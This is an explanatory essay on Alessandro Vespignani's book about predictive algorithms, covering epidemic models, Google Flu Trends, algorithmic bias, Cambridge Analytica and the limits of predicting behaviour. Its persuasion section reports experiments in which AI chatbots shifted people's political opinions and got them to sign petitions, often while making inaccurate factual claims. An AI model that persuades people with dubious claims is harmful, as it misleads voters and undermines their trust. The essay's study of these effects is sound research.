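# Alessandro Vespignani on the risks and governance of predictive algorithms

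## Vespignani's work and the science behind the book

Alessandro Vespignani (born 1965) is an Italian-American physicist who forecasts epidemics with computer models. He is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where he directs the Network Science Institute, and president of the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin. In 2019 he and the journalist Rosita Rijtano published *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* ("The algorithm and the oracle"), a popular science book in Italian. They argue that computers can now predict much of what people and societies will do, and that this ability is a form of power that can help people change their future or help others manipulate them.

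Vespignani took his doctorate in Rome in 1993 and worked on phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in matter, such as freezing, that occur when huge numbers of particles act together. He later studied networks. Network science represents systems such as airlines, genes and social media as nodes joined by links, as Northeastern Global News' *Network science research expands to four cities on two continents* (2026) explains. His best-known result, from 2001 with Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, concerns networks in which most nodes have few links and a handful have an enormous number. In older epidemic models, a disease that is not infectious enough dies out. On these networks, the minimum infectivity a disease needs to persist falls towards zero as the network grows, because the highly connected nodes keep passing it on.

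His institute dates from 2015 and now has more than 120 researchers. One of its projects, Epistorm, tracks infectious diseases across the United States. The ISI Foundation in Turin appointed him president in October 2022 (ISI Foundation, *Prof. Alessandro Vespignani has been appointed as the new President*, 2022). In 2025 the European Physical Society gave him a prize for work on statistical physics and complex networks (ISI Foundation, *Alessandro Vespignani insignito del Premio EPS*, 2025).

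The book came out in June 2019 and runs to about 200 pages. Il Saggiatore's page for foreign publishers, *The Oracle and the Algorithm*, lists translation rights sold for Chinese, Hungarian, Turkish and Romanian, and offers an English proposal with the same title. The proposal may differ from the Italian text, and its title page names Vespignani and "Copioli", where the printed book has Rijtano instead of Copioli. It plans seven chapters. The first ones cover a physics of society, then machine learning and its forecasts of divorces, careers and book sales, including sales of this book. The fourth covers the failure of Google Flu Trends, a system for tracking influenza, and the fifth covers simulations that work on a different principle. The remaining chapters cover humanitarian uses and "the dark side of the force", and the plan ends with a short story about a day on which algorithms decide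 everything. The printed book seems to keep the main lines of this plan, since Alberto Felice De Toni's 2021 review of *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* lists complexity science, artificial intelligence and the mass of digital data as Vespignani's tools.

### Why society might be predictable

The idea of a physics of society dates back to at least the nineteenth century, when Adolphe Quetelet tried to characterise society with probability and statistics, through the concept of an "average man". According to the proposal, the idea did not get far because people seemed too complicated to fit into equations and nobody had enough information about their dealings with one another. Vespignani thinks two later developments have removed these obstacles.

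One is the science of complex systems, which studies what happens when many parts interact. An anthill, for example, has no planner. Each ant reacts in simple ways to its surroundings and to other ants, and the colony's organisation comes out of many of these reactions. The proposal calls the belief in a central planner the "queen bee myth" and says that flocks of birds, fads and the polarisation of opinion work in the same leaderless way. If that is right, a modeller needs only the rules by which people affect one another, not a full psychology of each person (the "social atom", in the proposal's phrase). This makes the task smaller but not necessarily easy, since turbulence also arises from simple interactions and is notoriously hard to predict.

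The other development is data. Phones log movements, card payments indicate living standards, and searches and "likes" reveal tastes. The proposal puts the world's data output at two exabytes (two billion gigabytes) a day and compares this to a pile of DVDs as high as four Eiffel Towers, but a pile holding that much would be hundreds of kilometres high.

A less precise number in the proposal matters more. The proposal says that people are no longer so unpredictable once one looks at the social aggregate, and that "90 percent of the things we do are easily foreseeable". It gives no source for the figure, and the sentence moves from a claim about groups to what sounds like a claim about each person. Regular behavior in crowds does not imply that 90 percent of each person's actions are foreseeable.

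Vespignani had made the case more carefully ten years earlier in *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems*, a short article in *Science* (Vespignani, 2009). Forecasters could project the path of a hurricane but not of the next pandemic, he wrote, because meteorologists start from the physical laws of fluids and gases, whereas anyone forecasting a society starts from limited knowledge of how people move, perceive risk and adopt new behaviour. He thought the gap was closing. Researchers had used banknote-tracking websites to approximate human travel, and had followed 100,000 people for six months through their mobile phones. Vespignani also used the term "social atom" in the article, but he thought science was ready to move beyond individuals and small groups to "social aggregate states" of millions, much as physics had moved from single atoms to the properties of matter.

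Epidemics show why the structure of the aggregate matters. The Black Death spread slowly across Europe, roughly like a stain, and diffusion equations describe it adequately. A modern epidemic travels along air routes, so an outbreak in Southeast Asia soon reaches Europe and North America. Traffic on those routes is extremely uneven, which led Vespignani to conclude that travel restrictions alone will not contain a global epidemic unless they cut mobility by at least 90%.

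The same article describes a difficulty that weather forecasters do not have, which is that people respond to forecasts. If a health agency predicts a bad epidemic and people stay at home, the epidemic may turn out mild and the prediction wrong, even though it was sound when the agency made it. In Vespignani's words, "the predictions themselves are part of the system dynamic". He called dependence on adaptive behaviour the major roadblock to finding out how predictable such systems are. Data from normal times are least useful in a crisis, when people behave in ways that have not been observed before.

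### Two ways to predict

Predictive algorithms are computer procedures that turn data into an estimate of what will happen. The proposal distinguishes two kinds, using the example of predicting in January that August will be warm. A person who remembers earlier summers can expect 20 to 30 °C without knowing any astronomy. Machine learning similarly finds regularities in past examples and extends them, and it can pick up patterns far too complex for a human to notice. The alternative is to start from the Earth's motion around the Sun and calculate why the seasons change. This second kind, called a mechanistic model, contains explicit rules about how the system works and uses them to calculate what happens next.

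The two methods give the same answer for an ordinary August, but different answers when conditions change. If the Earth's axis had tilted further last year, past temperature records would be misleading, while the calculation would still work with the new angle. Mechanistic models are therefore suited to questions about things that have not happened yet, such as a new virus or a closed airport. Their weakness is that somebody has to supply the right rules. Astronomers know the rules they need, but the rules for a society are partly guesswork, and a model that lacks an important rule can be badly wrong however much data it is given.

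Vespignani's own field combines the two, using rules for transmission and numbers fitted to past outbreaks. His models run on what the proposal calls synthetic worlds. One such world might be a digital copy of a neighbourhood whose inhabitants statistically match the real ones in their jobs, numbers of children and travel habits. The modeller can then simulate a virus or a flood there and see what happens.

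The qualification "statistically speaking" matters, because a forecast for a population is a different thing from a forecast about a person. Suppose that each of a million people runs a 10 percent risk of infection, independently of the others. The total will almost certainly fall within a thousand of 100,000. Yet for any one of them the forecast is still just 10 percent. Chance events cancel out in the sum and do not cancel out in a single life. (Real infections are not independent, since one causes the next, so the real uncertainty about the total is a good deal wider.)

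Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the risk of local Zika virus transmission in the contiguous US*, a study from Vespignani's group, illustrate the point. Their simulation contains individual infected travellers, each with an arrival airport and a home, but the program assigns the homes at random, more often where more people live. They ran the procedure a million times. For a place *x* and a period Δ*t*, they set *n* to 1 if a run produced a detectable local outbreak (at least 20 infections from a single imported case) and to 0 if it did not. The risk is the average over the *N* runs:

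*r*(*x*, Δ*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *nᵢ*(*x*, Δ*t*)

A risk of one half means that an outbreak occurred in half of the simulated epidemics. Counties above that level held only 0.71 percent of the population. Miami-Dade in Florida and Cameron in Texas, the two counties that did have local transmission, both had risks above one quarter. A health department can use these numbers to decide where to send its inspectors. They don't describe any actual resident of Miami, and good results of this kind are not evidence that an algorithm can identify which couples will divorce, although the proposal describes both as prediction.

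### The Zika forecast

The proposal's main example is Zika, a virus that usually causes mild illness or none but can damage the brain of an unborn child. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in February 2016, six months before the Rio Olympics. Vespignani's team had modelled Ebola in 2014, but Ebola passes from person to person. Zika spreads mostly through *Aedes* mosquitoes, so the model needed a mosquito population as well as a human one.

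Vespignani and Copioli explain that the team built it by combining climate information with catches from mosquito traps to map the insects to within a few kilometres. The team overlaid this map on data about where people live, then added a database of air and ground travel, including daily commuting, for more than 190 countries. The travel data were essential because mosquitoes travel only short distances, while an infected passenger can carry the virus to another continent in hours.

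Sun and colleagues' transmission rules sort humans into four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. Mosquitoes have only the first three states because they never recover. An infectious mosquito can infect a susceptible human, and an infectious human can infect the next mosquito that bites. Temperature and the number of mosquitoes determine how fast this cycle runs in each place and season. Many of the biological values came from research on other diseases. In a Northeastern press release carried by Infection Control Today as *Study Reveals Large Disparity Between the Number of Reported and Projected Zika* (2016), team members explained that they had no data on Zika in its host mosquitoes and relied on the literature about dengue, malaria and chikungunya.

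The model's first results had 80 percent of the population catching the virus, which the proposal calls "a bust". Vespignani says that intuition then led him to the missing element, living conditions. Someone in a city-centre flat, or in any house with fly screens, gets fewer bites than someone in a poor suburb with the same climate and mosquitoes. In effect, everybody in the model had been equally exposed. Adding socioeconomic data made the estimates realistic, and the proposal says later events confirmed them.

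Adding a factor to a model after an unwelcome result can be a way of tuning it until it looks right. The team had some protection against this because, as Sun and colleagues explain, they calibrated the link between socioeconomic indicators and exposure on earlier outbreaks of mosquito-borne disease in populations that had not encountered the disease before. They used the resulting map of probabilities to determine which simulated people could be exposed to mosquitoes.

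Zhang, Sun and colleagues published the formal account, *Spread of Zika virus in the Americas*, in *PNAS* in 2017. Its abstract lists the ingredients that the proposal describes, including socioeconomic data. It does not mention the 80 percent run, so that part of the story relies on Vespignani's own account. The dates agree, as the paper estimates with 90 percent probability that the virus arrived in Brazil between August 2013 and April 2014. The proposal refers to projections for 2017 and 2018, but the infection curves in the abstract stop at February 2017.

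The dating ruled out the June 2014 football World Cup, a commonly suspected source of the outbreak, as the Network Science Institute's *Tracking the arrival and spread of Zika* (2017) points out. The model estimated that Haiti, Honduras and Puerto Rico were harder hit, relative to population, than Mexico and Colombia. It also estimated that 57,910 infections had entered the continental United States by early October 2016. An estimate from official US data was about 83,700. The institute calls the two figures comparable, though the model's is about 30 percent lower.

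The corrected model's estimates of how many people caught Zika were rightly lower than the earlier 80 percent, but they may have been too low in some places. In *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic*, Moore, Oidtman and colleagues (2020) used case reports from 15 countries and territories to estimate national infection rates, which ranged from 8.4 percent in Peru to 36.1 percent in Ecuador. In August 2016, the corrected model's preliminary figure for Puerto Rico was 10 percent. *Estimating incidence of infection from diverse data sources* (2021) put the island's total for that year at 19 to 33 percent. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because the epidemic there peaked two weeks after the preliminary figure came out.

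Local infection rates could be very high. *Impact of preexisting dengue immunity on Zika virus emergence* (2019) followed 1,453 residents of the Brazilian city of Salvador and estimated that 73 percent had caught Zika, with rates differing threefold inside a community of 0.17 square kilometres. A map accurate to a few kilometres cannot show such differences. *A review of models applied to the geographic spread of Zika virus* (2021) judged the role of living conditions in the spread "inconclusive", since it varies with the factor and the scale studied. The proposal's word "confirmed" is therefore too strong. Vespignani was more guarded in the 2016 release. He declined to call the results forecasts, a word he kept for cases where he trusted the past data, and instead called them projections, meaning plausible paths that followed from a number of assumptions.

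### The forecaster as oracle

People who receive a forecast easily miss such distinctions, which makes the oracle in the book's title relevant. According to De Toni, Vespignani admits in the published book, with some self-mockery, that he regards himself as a modern oracle who relies on data and scientific method instead of ritual. The proposal emphasizes the status of ancient seers. They were rich and famous, they went to war with the armies, and cities consulted them before any important decision. In the *Iliad*, a prophecy by the seer Calchas sets off the quarrel between Achilles and Agamemnon. Vespignani and Copioli write that whoever has the data and the algorithms today has the same gift.

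The comparison is less flattering to forecasters than it may seem. The proposal's introduction takes its epigraph from Euripides, whose *Iphigenia in Aulis* describes a seer as a man who "with luck tells the truth sometimes". Even so, the seer Calchas had a place beside the kings. Oracles had authority because people believed they could see the future, and leaders acted on their predictions before anyone could know whether they were true.

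## How predictions about people fail: error, bias and opacity

Google Flu Trends estimated the current level of flu in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but this figure usually came out about two weeks late, while search data was available immediately. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures, and used 45 of them to make the estimates. The system had no rules about how flu passes between people, so it belongs with machine learning rather than with the mechanistic models that Vespignani builds.

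In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that the system was showing more than double the CDC's share of visits. Vespignani and three political scientists, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and Gary King, examined the failure in *Science*, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). The fourth chapter of the book proposal has nearly the same title. The four found that the system had already overshot by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season, and that from August 2011 it was too high in 100 weeks out of 108. One week's error also predicted the next week's, and the errors varied with the time of year, so ordinary statistical methods could have removed a good part of them.

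A much simpler forecast, which projected the CDC's delayed figures forward using the usual seasonal pattern, was more accurate than Google's system. Its average error was 0.311, against 0.486 for Google's on the same scale. Even official data three weeks old gave a better picture of current flu. Combining the CDC and Google data reduced the error to 0.232, which suggests that the searches contained useful information but that it was a mistake to rely on them alone.

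Vespignani and his co-authors blamed two things. One was "big data hubris", the assumption that a mass of data can replace traditional data collection instead of adding to it. Google had 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match them against. If a term unrelated to flu had, say, a one-in-a-million chance of closely matching the flu data, about 50 such terms would still pass the test. Google's developers had to remove seasonal terms by hand, including searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season. The resulting system was "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it completely missed the nonseasonal 2009 flu pandemic.

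The other cause was Google's repeated changes to its search engine. The company reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is indirect. Searches about flu treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, closely followed the system's errors. A rival explanation was that alarming news coverage had prompted healthy people to search for flu information. That could explain one bad season but hardly two years of overestimates, and the system had withstood earlier scares.

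Nobody outside Google could rebuild the system to settle the matter. Google never published the 45 search terms, and the few examples it released seemed misleading. Its public tool, Google Correlate, could find searches that matched a given curve, but it used national data, while the original system had used regional data. When the four researchers tried the tool, it returned none of the published sample terms. Privacy was a good reason to withhold individual searches, but not weekly totals.

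Google revised the system in October 2013, and the same researchers evaluated the following season in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. In *Twitter*, a published reply, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote that these problems were not inherent to big data. The *Parable* recommended continually recalibrating the system against official figures and using search data where the CDC had little to offer, such as for very local estimates that could feed simulations of an epidemic.

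### Where bias comes from

Bias is systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups, unlike an inflated national total, which affects everyone alike. Vespignani and Copioli say it gets into an algorithm when programmers write their unconscious prejudices into the software or when the program picks up prejudices from the data it has analysed. Their proposal gives no example of either, so the examples in this section come from other writers.

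The automation of welfare in the United States, which Virginia Eubanks investigated in *Automating Inequality* (2017), illustrates the influence of designers. Corazza (2021) summarises Eubanks's argument in *L'intelligenza collettiva al tempo delle piattaforme digitali*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna. Public agencies adopted software to decide who qualifies for benefits and to predict which families will neglect or abuse their children. Its promoters promised efficiency and impartiality, but a program that selects the deserving needs a definition of "deserving", and Eubanks shows how much that definition has changed. In the early nineteenth century it covered people who could not work, such as the old and the sick. Under the New Deal of the 1930s it covered people who could work but had temporarily lost their jobs, while those with lasting difficulties got little. Data cannot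 show which definition is correct, so whoever specifies the program has to choose one, and the choice then looks like a technical setting.

The proposal's phrase "unconscious prejudices" only partly fits this case. Eubanks found that the predictive models tended to portray poor people as unreliable parents, which their designers may not have intended. But she also argues that after welfare rights were won in the 1960s, their opponents used automation to keep people from claiming them. Training programmers to notice their prejudices would not change a deliberate policy like that.

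An algorithm can pick up bias from past data even if its designer isn't prejudiced. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney ran many searches to find out how an algorithm came to associate Black people's names with searches of criminal records. Dominique Cardon, in a text on the Italian site Doppiozero, explains that the program had no rule for telling Black people from white people. It reproduced a pattern in earlier users' clicks, which had more often connected names common among Black people with criminal records. Removing a "race" column would not have prevented this bias, because the program didn't have one.

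Predictions can also spoil the data that later predictions use. Some police forces use software to forecast where crime will concentrate. Corazza, following the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, points out that the software works from earlier police activity, which makes poor districts look more dangerous. The police then patrol those districts more, record more offences there and feed the records back into the program. This feedback loop makes the forecast appear to come true whether or not crime has risen. A police force that measures crime by its own records has no independent count to expose its errors, as Google had with the CDC's.

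### Opacity and what disclosure can do about it

Corazza calls knowledge "oracular" when nobody can challenge it because the method that produced it is inaccessible. He is criticising the "end of theory", the idea, popularised by a 2008 article in *Wired*, that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Scientists have always had prejudices and funders, he argues, but open data and repeated experiments let others catch their mistakes. A company that holds both the data and the method removes that safeguard. The flu system supports his argument, because outsiders could see from the public official figures that it was wrong but could not establish why.

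That was a case of secrecy, which companies use to stay ahead of competitors, protect sensitive information or stop people from gaming the system. The remedy is to disclose what data the program uses, what it is supposed to predict and which compromises its designers made, without necessarily publishing the code. Corazza quotes Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Agata Foryciarz and Daniel Laufer, who argue that "black box" is often a convenient label for a system simple enough to explain. Disclosing the search terms and their weekly totals would have removed much of the secrecy around Google Flu Trends. Gaming is a more serious concern, because a company that knew which searches counted could generate them. Giving independent inspectors confidential access would address that concern better than full publication.

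Technical complexity is a separate problem that opening the files does not solve. Sciacca, in *Intelligenza artificiale. Appunti sulla cd. giustizia predittiva*, a text on predictive justice, explains that advanced machine learning works from statistical correlations, not from causes or logical deduction, so the reasoning behind a decision is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify. Large systems also combine code that many teams keep changing, so there may be no single programmer who understands the whole. It helps to disclose test results that show how often the system is wrong on new cases, how often it is wrong for each group of people, and whether it predicts better than a simple rule. Such tests would have caught Google's error early.

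Numerico (2019), in *Social network e algoritmi di machine learning*, argues that judging algorithms by their outputs alone is not enough, because those who control the data know far more than everyone else. A company that chooses its own tests can choose flattering ones, so test results are most useful when the company also discloses its data and design choices.

Finally, people may not know that anyone has made a prediction about them. A woman whose name brings up offers of criminal records has no reason to suspect that other names bring up something else. Even a one-line formula published in full is opaque to her if she does not know that somebody has applied it to her. The remedy is to tell people that a prediction was made about them, who made it and what decision it affected. They still will not know how the program works, but without this notice they cannot ask. Corazza (2023), in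 *Algoritmi come oracoli?*, goes further than disclosure and wants schools and universities to use digital systems under public control.

### Is 90 percent of behaviour foreseeable?

The proposal gives no source for its 90 percent figure. The closest published figure is 93 percent, from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). The study used three months of anonymous phone data on 50,000 people, drawn at random from 10 million, according to Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The press release's title is broader than the study, which measured only movement from place to place.

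The figure is also a theoretical limit, where the title suggests a score. Song and colleagues calculated each person's entropy, the uncertainty that remains about where someone will be once their earlier movements are known. An entropy of zero bits means certainty, and one bit is like a coin toss between two places. For a person with entropy *S* who visits *N* places, the best success rate Π that any program could reach is given by

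*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

As an illustration, somebody with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits would have a limit of about 93 percent.

Real programs can come close to such limits. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, put the limit there at 88 percent. Simple models that predict a person's next location from recent ones were right 87 percent of the time for one class of trajectories and 95 percent for another. The proposal's figure of 90 percent is close to these results for everyday movement.

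But high scores of this kind are easier to get than they sound, because people mostly stay where they are. *From A to B* (2016), which used satellite-positioning data from 604 people, notes that limits above 90 percent came from studies that predicted where a person would be in the next time interval. If someone changes place four times a day, the rule "in an hour they will be where they are now" is right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83 percent. With predictions every quarter of an hour, the same rule scores 96 percent, though it never predicts a move. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also stresses that the result depends on the scale in space and time. Moves are harder to predict. Cuttone and Lehmann (2018), in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, found that 20 to 25 percent of them lead to places the person has not visited before,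 and a program that chooses only among known places gets all of these wrong.

Predicting how someone's life will turn out over several years is harder still. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American families. The teams had survey data covering the children from birth to age nine, and had to predict their situation at fifteen, including whether the family had been evicted or a parent had lost a job. The organisers held back some of the answers to score the entries. In the results, published in 2020, no entry was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

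Six outcomes are not many, and somebody might have chosen the wrong six. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. They scored the results by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is what happened, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. Perfect prediction scores 1, and giving everyone the average scores 0. The median outcome scored 0.03. For 31 percent of outcomes the selected model did no better than the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01.

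The exceptions were mostly things that change slowly or follow an obvious course. Predictions of a child's height at fifteen scored about 0.6, and sex and height at age nine were enough to get nearly that score. Predictions of household income scored 0.53. Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families for these tests and used standard methods, so bigger datasets or newer techniques may do better. Some of the difficulty may remain even then. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to learn why such predictions fail, and concluded that the causes may apply broadly.

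### What newer AI models can predict

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, draw on knowledge from vast amounts of text, and they have improved on some of this. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. They gave it part of a person's record and asked it for answers they had withheld. Across 29 domains it got 50.4 percent right on average, against 39.3 to 41.8 percent for three leading general-purpose models. In four domains left out of its prediction training, it got 39.1 percent right.

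Most of this "behaviour" consists of answers to questionnaires, for example on whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable, which don't show whether the person actually cheats. Chiron did better with groups. Tested on 15 experiments it had not seen, it got the direction of the effect right in 90.5 percent of cases. A direction is easier to predict than one person's answer among several options, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap fits Vespignani's argument that people are more predictable in aggregate than individually.

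Scores for individual answers can flatter a program in yet another way. If most people rate something near 70 out of 100, a program that answers 70 for everybody will usually be close, though it knows nothing about anybody. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed this advantage by checking whether language models could predict how each person differed from the average answer. In four public datasets the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 percent of those differences. Giving everyone the average scored better than the models in all four. (The models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since overtaken.)

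In one dataset, the same participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variation between people was stable, so random answers do not explain the models' poor predictions. The models had long descriptions of each person and still missed most of this stable variation. People's earlier answers to the same questions were far more informative. Ahn and colleagues' result therefore leaves room for much better prediction by anyone who holds the right records, which lends some support to Vespignani's concern about who has the data.

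Results also vary greatly by subject. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, asked how much data on a specific question a researcher would need to match a language model's predictions. Using a long-running American survey of household income, they found that the models carried considerable information about some economic variables and much less about others. More favourable results come from *Large language models predict cognition and education*, which used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The predictions nearly matched or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment, though the researchers caution that this generation's schooling may not resemble today's.

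The proposal's figure of 90 percent can hold if every hour spent asleep or at a desk counts as one of "the things we do", but it does not hold for the divorces and careers the proposal also covers, or for anything else in these studies that people could not foresee themselves.

### False alarms

Even a test that deserved the figure could mislead. Consider an invented example. Of 10,000 people, 100 will do the thing that an algorithm is meant to predict, and the algorithm is right for 90 percent of those who will and 90 percent of those who won't. It correctly flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 10 percent of the other 9,900, which is 990 people. That makes 1,080 flags, of which 90 are correct:

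90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3 percent

Eleven out of every twelve people flagged would never have done what the algorithm predicted, even though the algorithm is correct for 90 percent of the population. A useless algorithm that flagged nobody would be correct for 99 percent.

So many flags are wrong because the event is rare. In the Fragile Families data, about 6 percent of families had faced eviction. At that rate, the same test would flag 1,480 people in 10,000 and be right about 540 of them, a little over a third. In the original example, the test could catch 90 of the 100 and be right about half its flags only if it wrongly flagged just 90 of the other 9,900 people, an error rate below 1 percent.

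How much these errors matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a city sends them all a letter offering help with the rent, it wastes some postage on the false alarms. If the algorithm predicts child abuse and each flag leads to a home visit, investigators visit 990 families who were never going to abuse a child and miss ten of the hundred families the system was built to find.

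## The 2019 warnings about data, manipulation and power, and the proposed remedies

In their book proposal, Vespignani and Copioli write that people are "hardly aware" of how much personal information they provide every day. Algorithms turn this information into predictions, some of which already replace people's own choices, such as what Amazon suggests or which posts a social network displays. Whoever holds the predictions can then present information differently to different people, so that "every predictive model becomes a marketing strategy, perhaps a political strategy". Vespignani and Copioli warn that an algorithm could eventually define the future as well as predict it.

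Getting from prediction to influence takes more than accuracy. A campaign that correctly identifies a loyal Republican knows how that person will vote, but not whether any advertisement would change the vote. For that it needs a different quantity:

effect = P(votes for the candidate, having seen the message) − P(votes for the candidate, not having seen it)

A campaign gains nothing by targeting a voter who is 95 percent likely to support its candidate with or without its message, even though that vote is easy to predict. It is worth spending a little money on a voter whose probability of support the message would raise from 50 to 52 percent, but that person's vote is nearly impossible to predict. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so measuring its effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees it.

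### Cambridge Analytica

The proposal's main political example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on American elections. According to Vespignani and Copioli, it used the Facebook accounts of 50 million American citizens to work out which party they favoured and to send them targeted messages, a practice known as microtargeting. The 50 million figure was an early estimate that covered Facebook users worldwide. By 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, was using a figure of 87 million, according to its statement in PogoWasRight's *Findings, recommendations and actions from ICO investigation into data analytics*.

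According to the ICO's (2020) final letter to Parliament, the company eventually received data on about 30 million registered American voters. This figure matches neither number above, but it fits the proposal's sentence. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a Facebook app. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate.

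The app included a personality quiz. Kogan combined the answers with users' "likes" to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. His company sold the data to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent, which used names, dates of birth and locations to match the records with voter files and consumer data it already held. Machine learning was then used to score each voter on partisanship and other traits, and to identify from those scores groups of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements.

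Little of this was unusual. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Most of its data science relied on free, widely used software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and internal messages showed that staff also had doubts. The ICO suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine whether any particular campaign activity had used Kogan's data. It found no involvement by SCL in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union beyond early enquiries and some analysis of a political party's membership data.

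The misuse of data is well established. Kogan's app took information from millions of people who had never installed it, and he sold the data even though Facebook had refused him extended access. Nexa's *Cambridge Analytica* reports that the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 and the Italian data protection authority fined it a further €1 million. Both fines were for the handling of data, and neither authority had to show that it had changed anyone's vote.

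The ICO did not show that nobody had, either. Some of the devices it seized were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had received the ICO's evidence complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. For instance, it did not deal with a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. Such an effort could succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

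### Experiments on personalised persuasion

Ordinary campaign advertising is a low benchmark for political persuasion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that it moves vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Conversations with AI models can persuade people much more, though mostly not because the models have information about them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models, most of which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Some models also received, or had trained on, personal information, including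 the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine further items such as age, gender and party.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence added another 2.29. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of the factual claims made under such conditions were inaccurate. On this evidence, a fluent model that makes many dubious factual claims is a greater danger to voters than one that uses their personal profiles.

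Some other experiments have found more benefit from personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive than generic ones, but also one in which messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better than a well-written generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. The models in the 2025 experiment worked from only an opinion, a short explanation and a few demographic facts, whereas a large technology company may have years of data on people's searches, purchases and movements. The result therefore doesn't show how much such a company could gain from using all of that data.

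Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The earlier experiment measured only opinions, so the small gain it found from personalisation may be a bad estimate of personalisation's effect on behaviour.

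The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore more plausibly use prediction to find inactive sympathisers than to change minds. Cambridge Analytica's partisanship scores, if accurate, would have been better suited to finding sympathisers. But the participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes only a minute. Neither experiment measured votes, and the researchers suspect that the main obstacle outside a paid survey is getting people to talk to the AI.

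### Rousseau and Baidu

The proposal's Italian case has less to do with prediction. It concerns Rousseau, the online platform through which the Five Star Movement, a political party, consulted its members. Vespignani and Copioli link Rousseau to "complexity, data and algorithms" and cite a book by Davide Casaleggio, who ran the platform. They report his claim that simple messages can easily condition people, who behave like "ant colonies". This resembles the proposal's own image of a leaderless hive, except that here somebody intends to steer the ants. Villaschi (2020), however, describes the platform as an internal party tool for selecting candidates, holding online votes and letting members propose laws, none of which requires forecasting what members will do.

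The documented problem with Rousseau was that nobody could properly check the votes. In April 2019 the Italian data protection authority fined the association behind it €50,000 and called the platform "vulnerable" to hackers, as the Associated Press (2019) reported. The association accused the authority's president, a former politician from a rival party, of bias, but the decision, quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *M5s, 50mila euro di multa Rousseau*, identified specific faults. The association had removed telephone numbers from voting records but left another unique identifier for each member, and without adequate audits it could not guarantee that votes were genuine, unaltered and secret. Anyone who can alter votes or look up how a member voted has power over a party, even without predictive algorithms.

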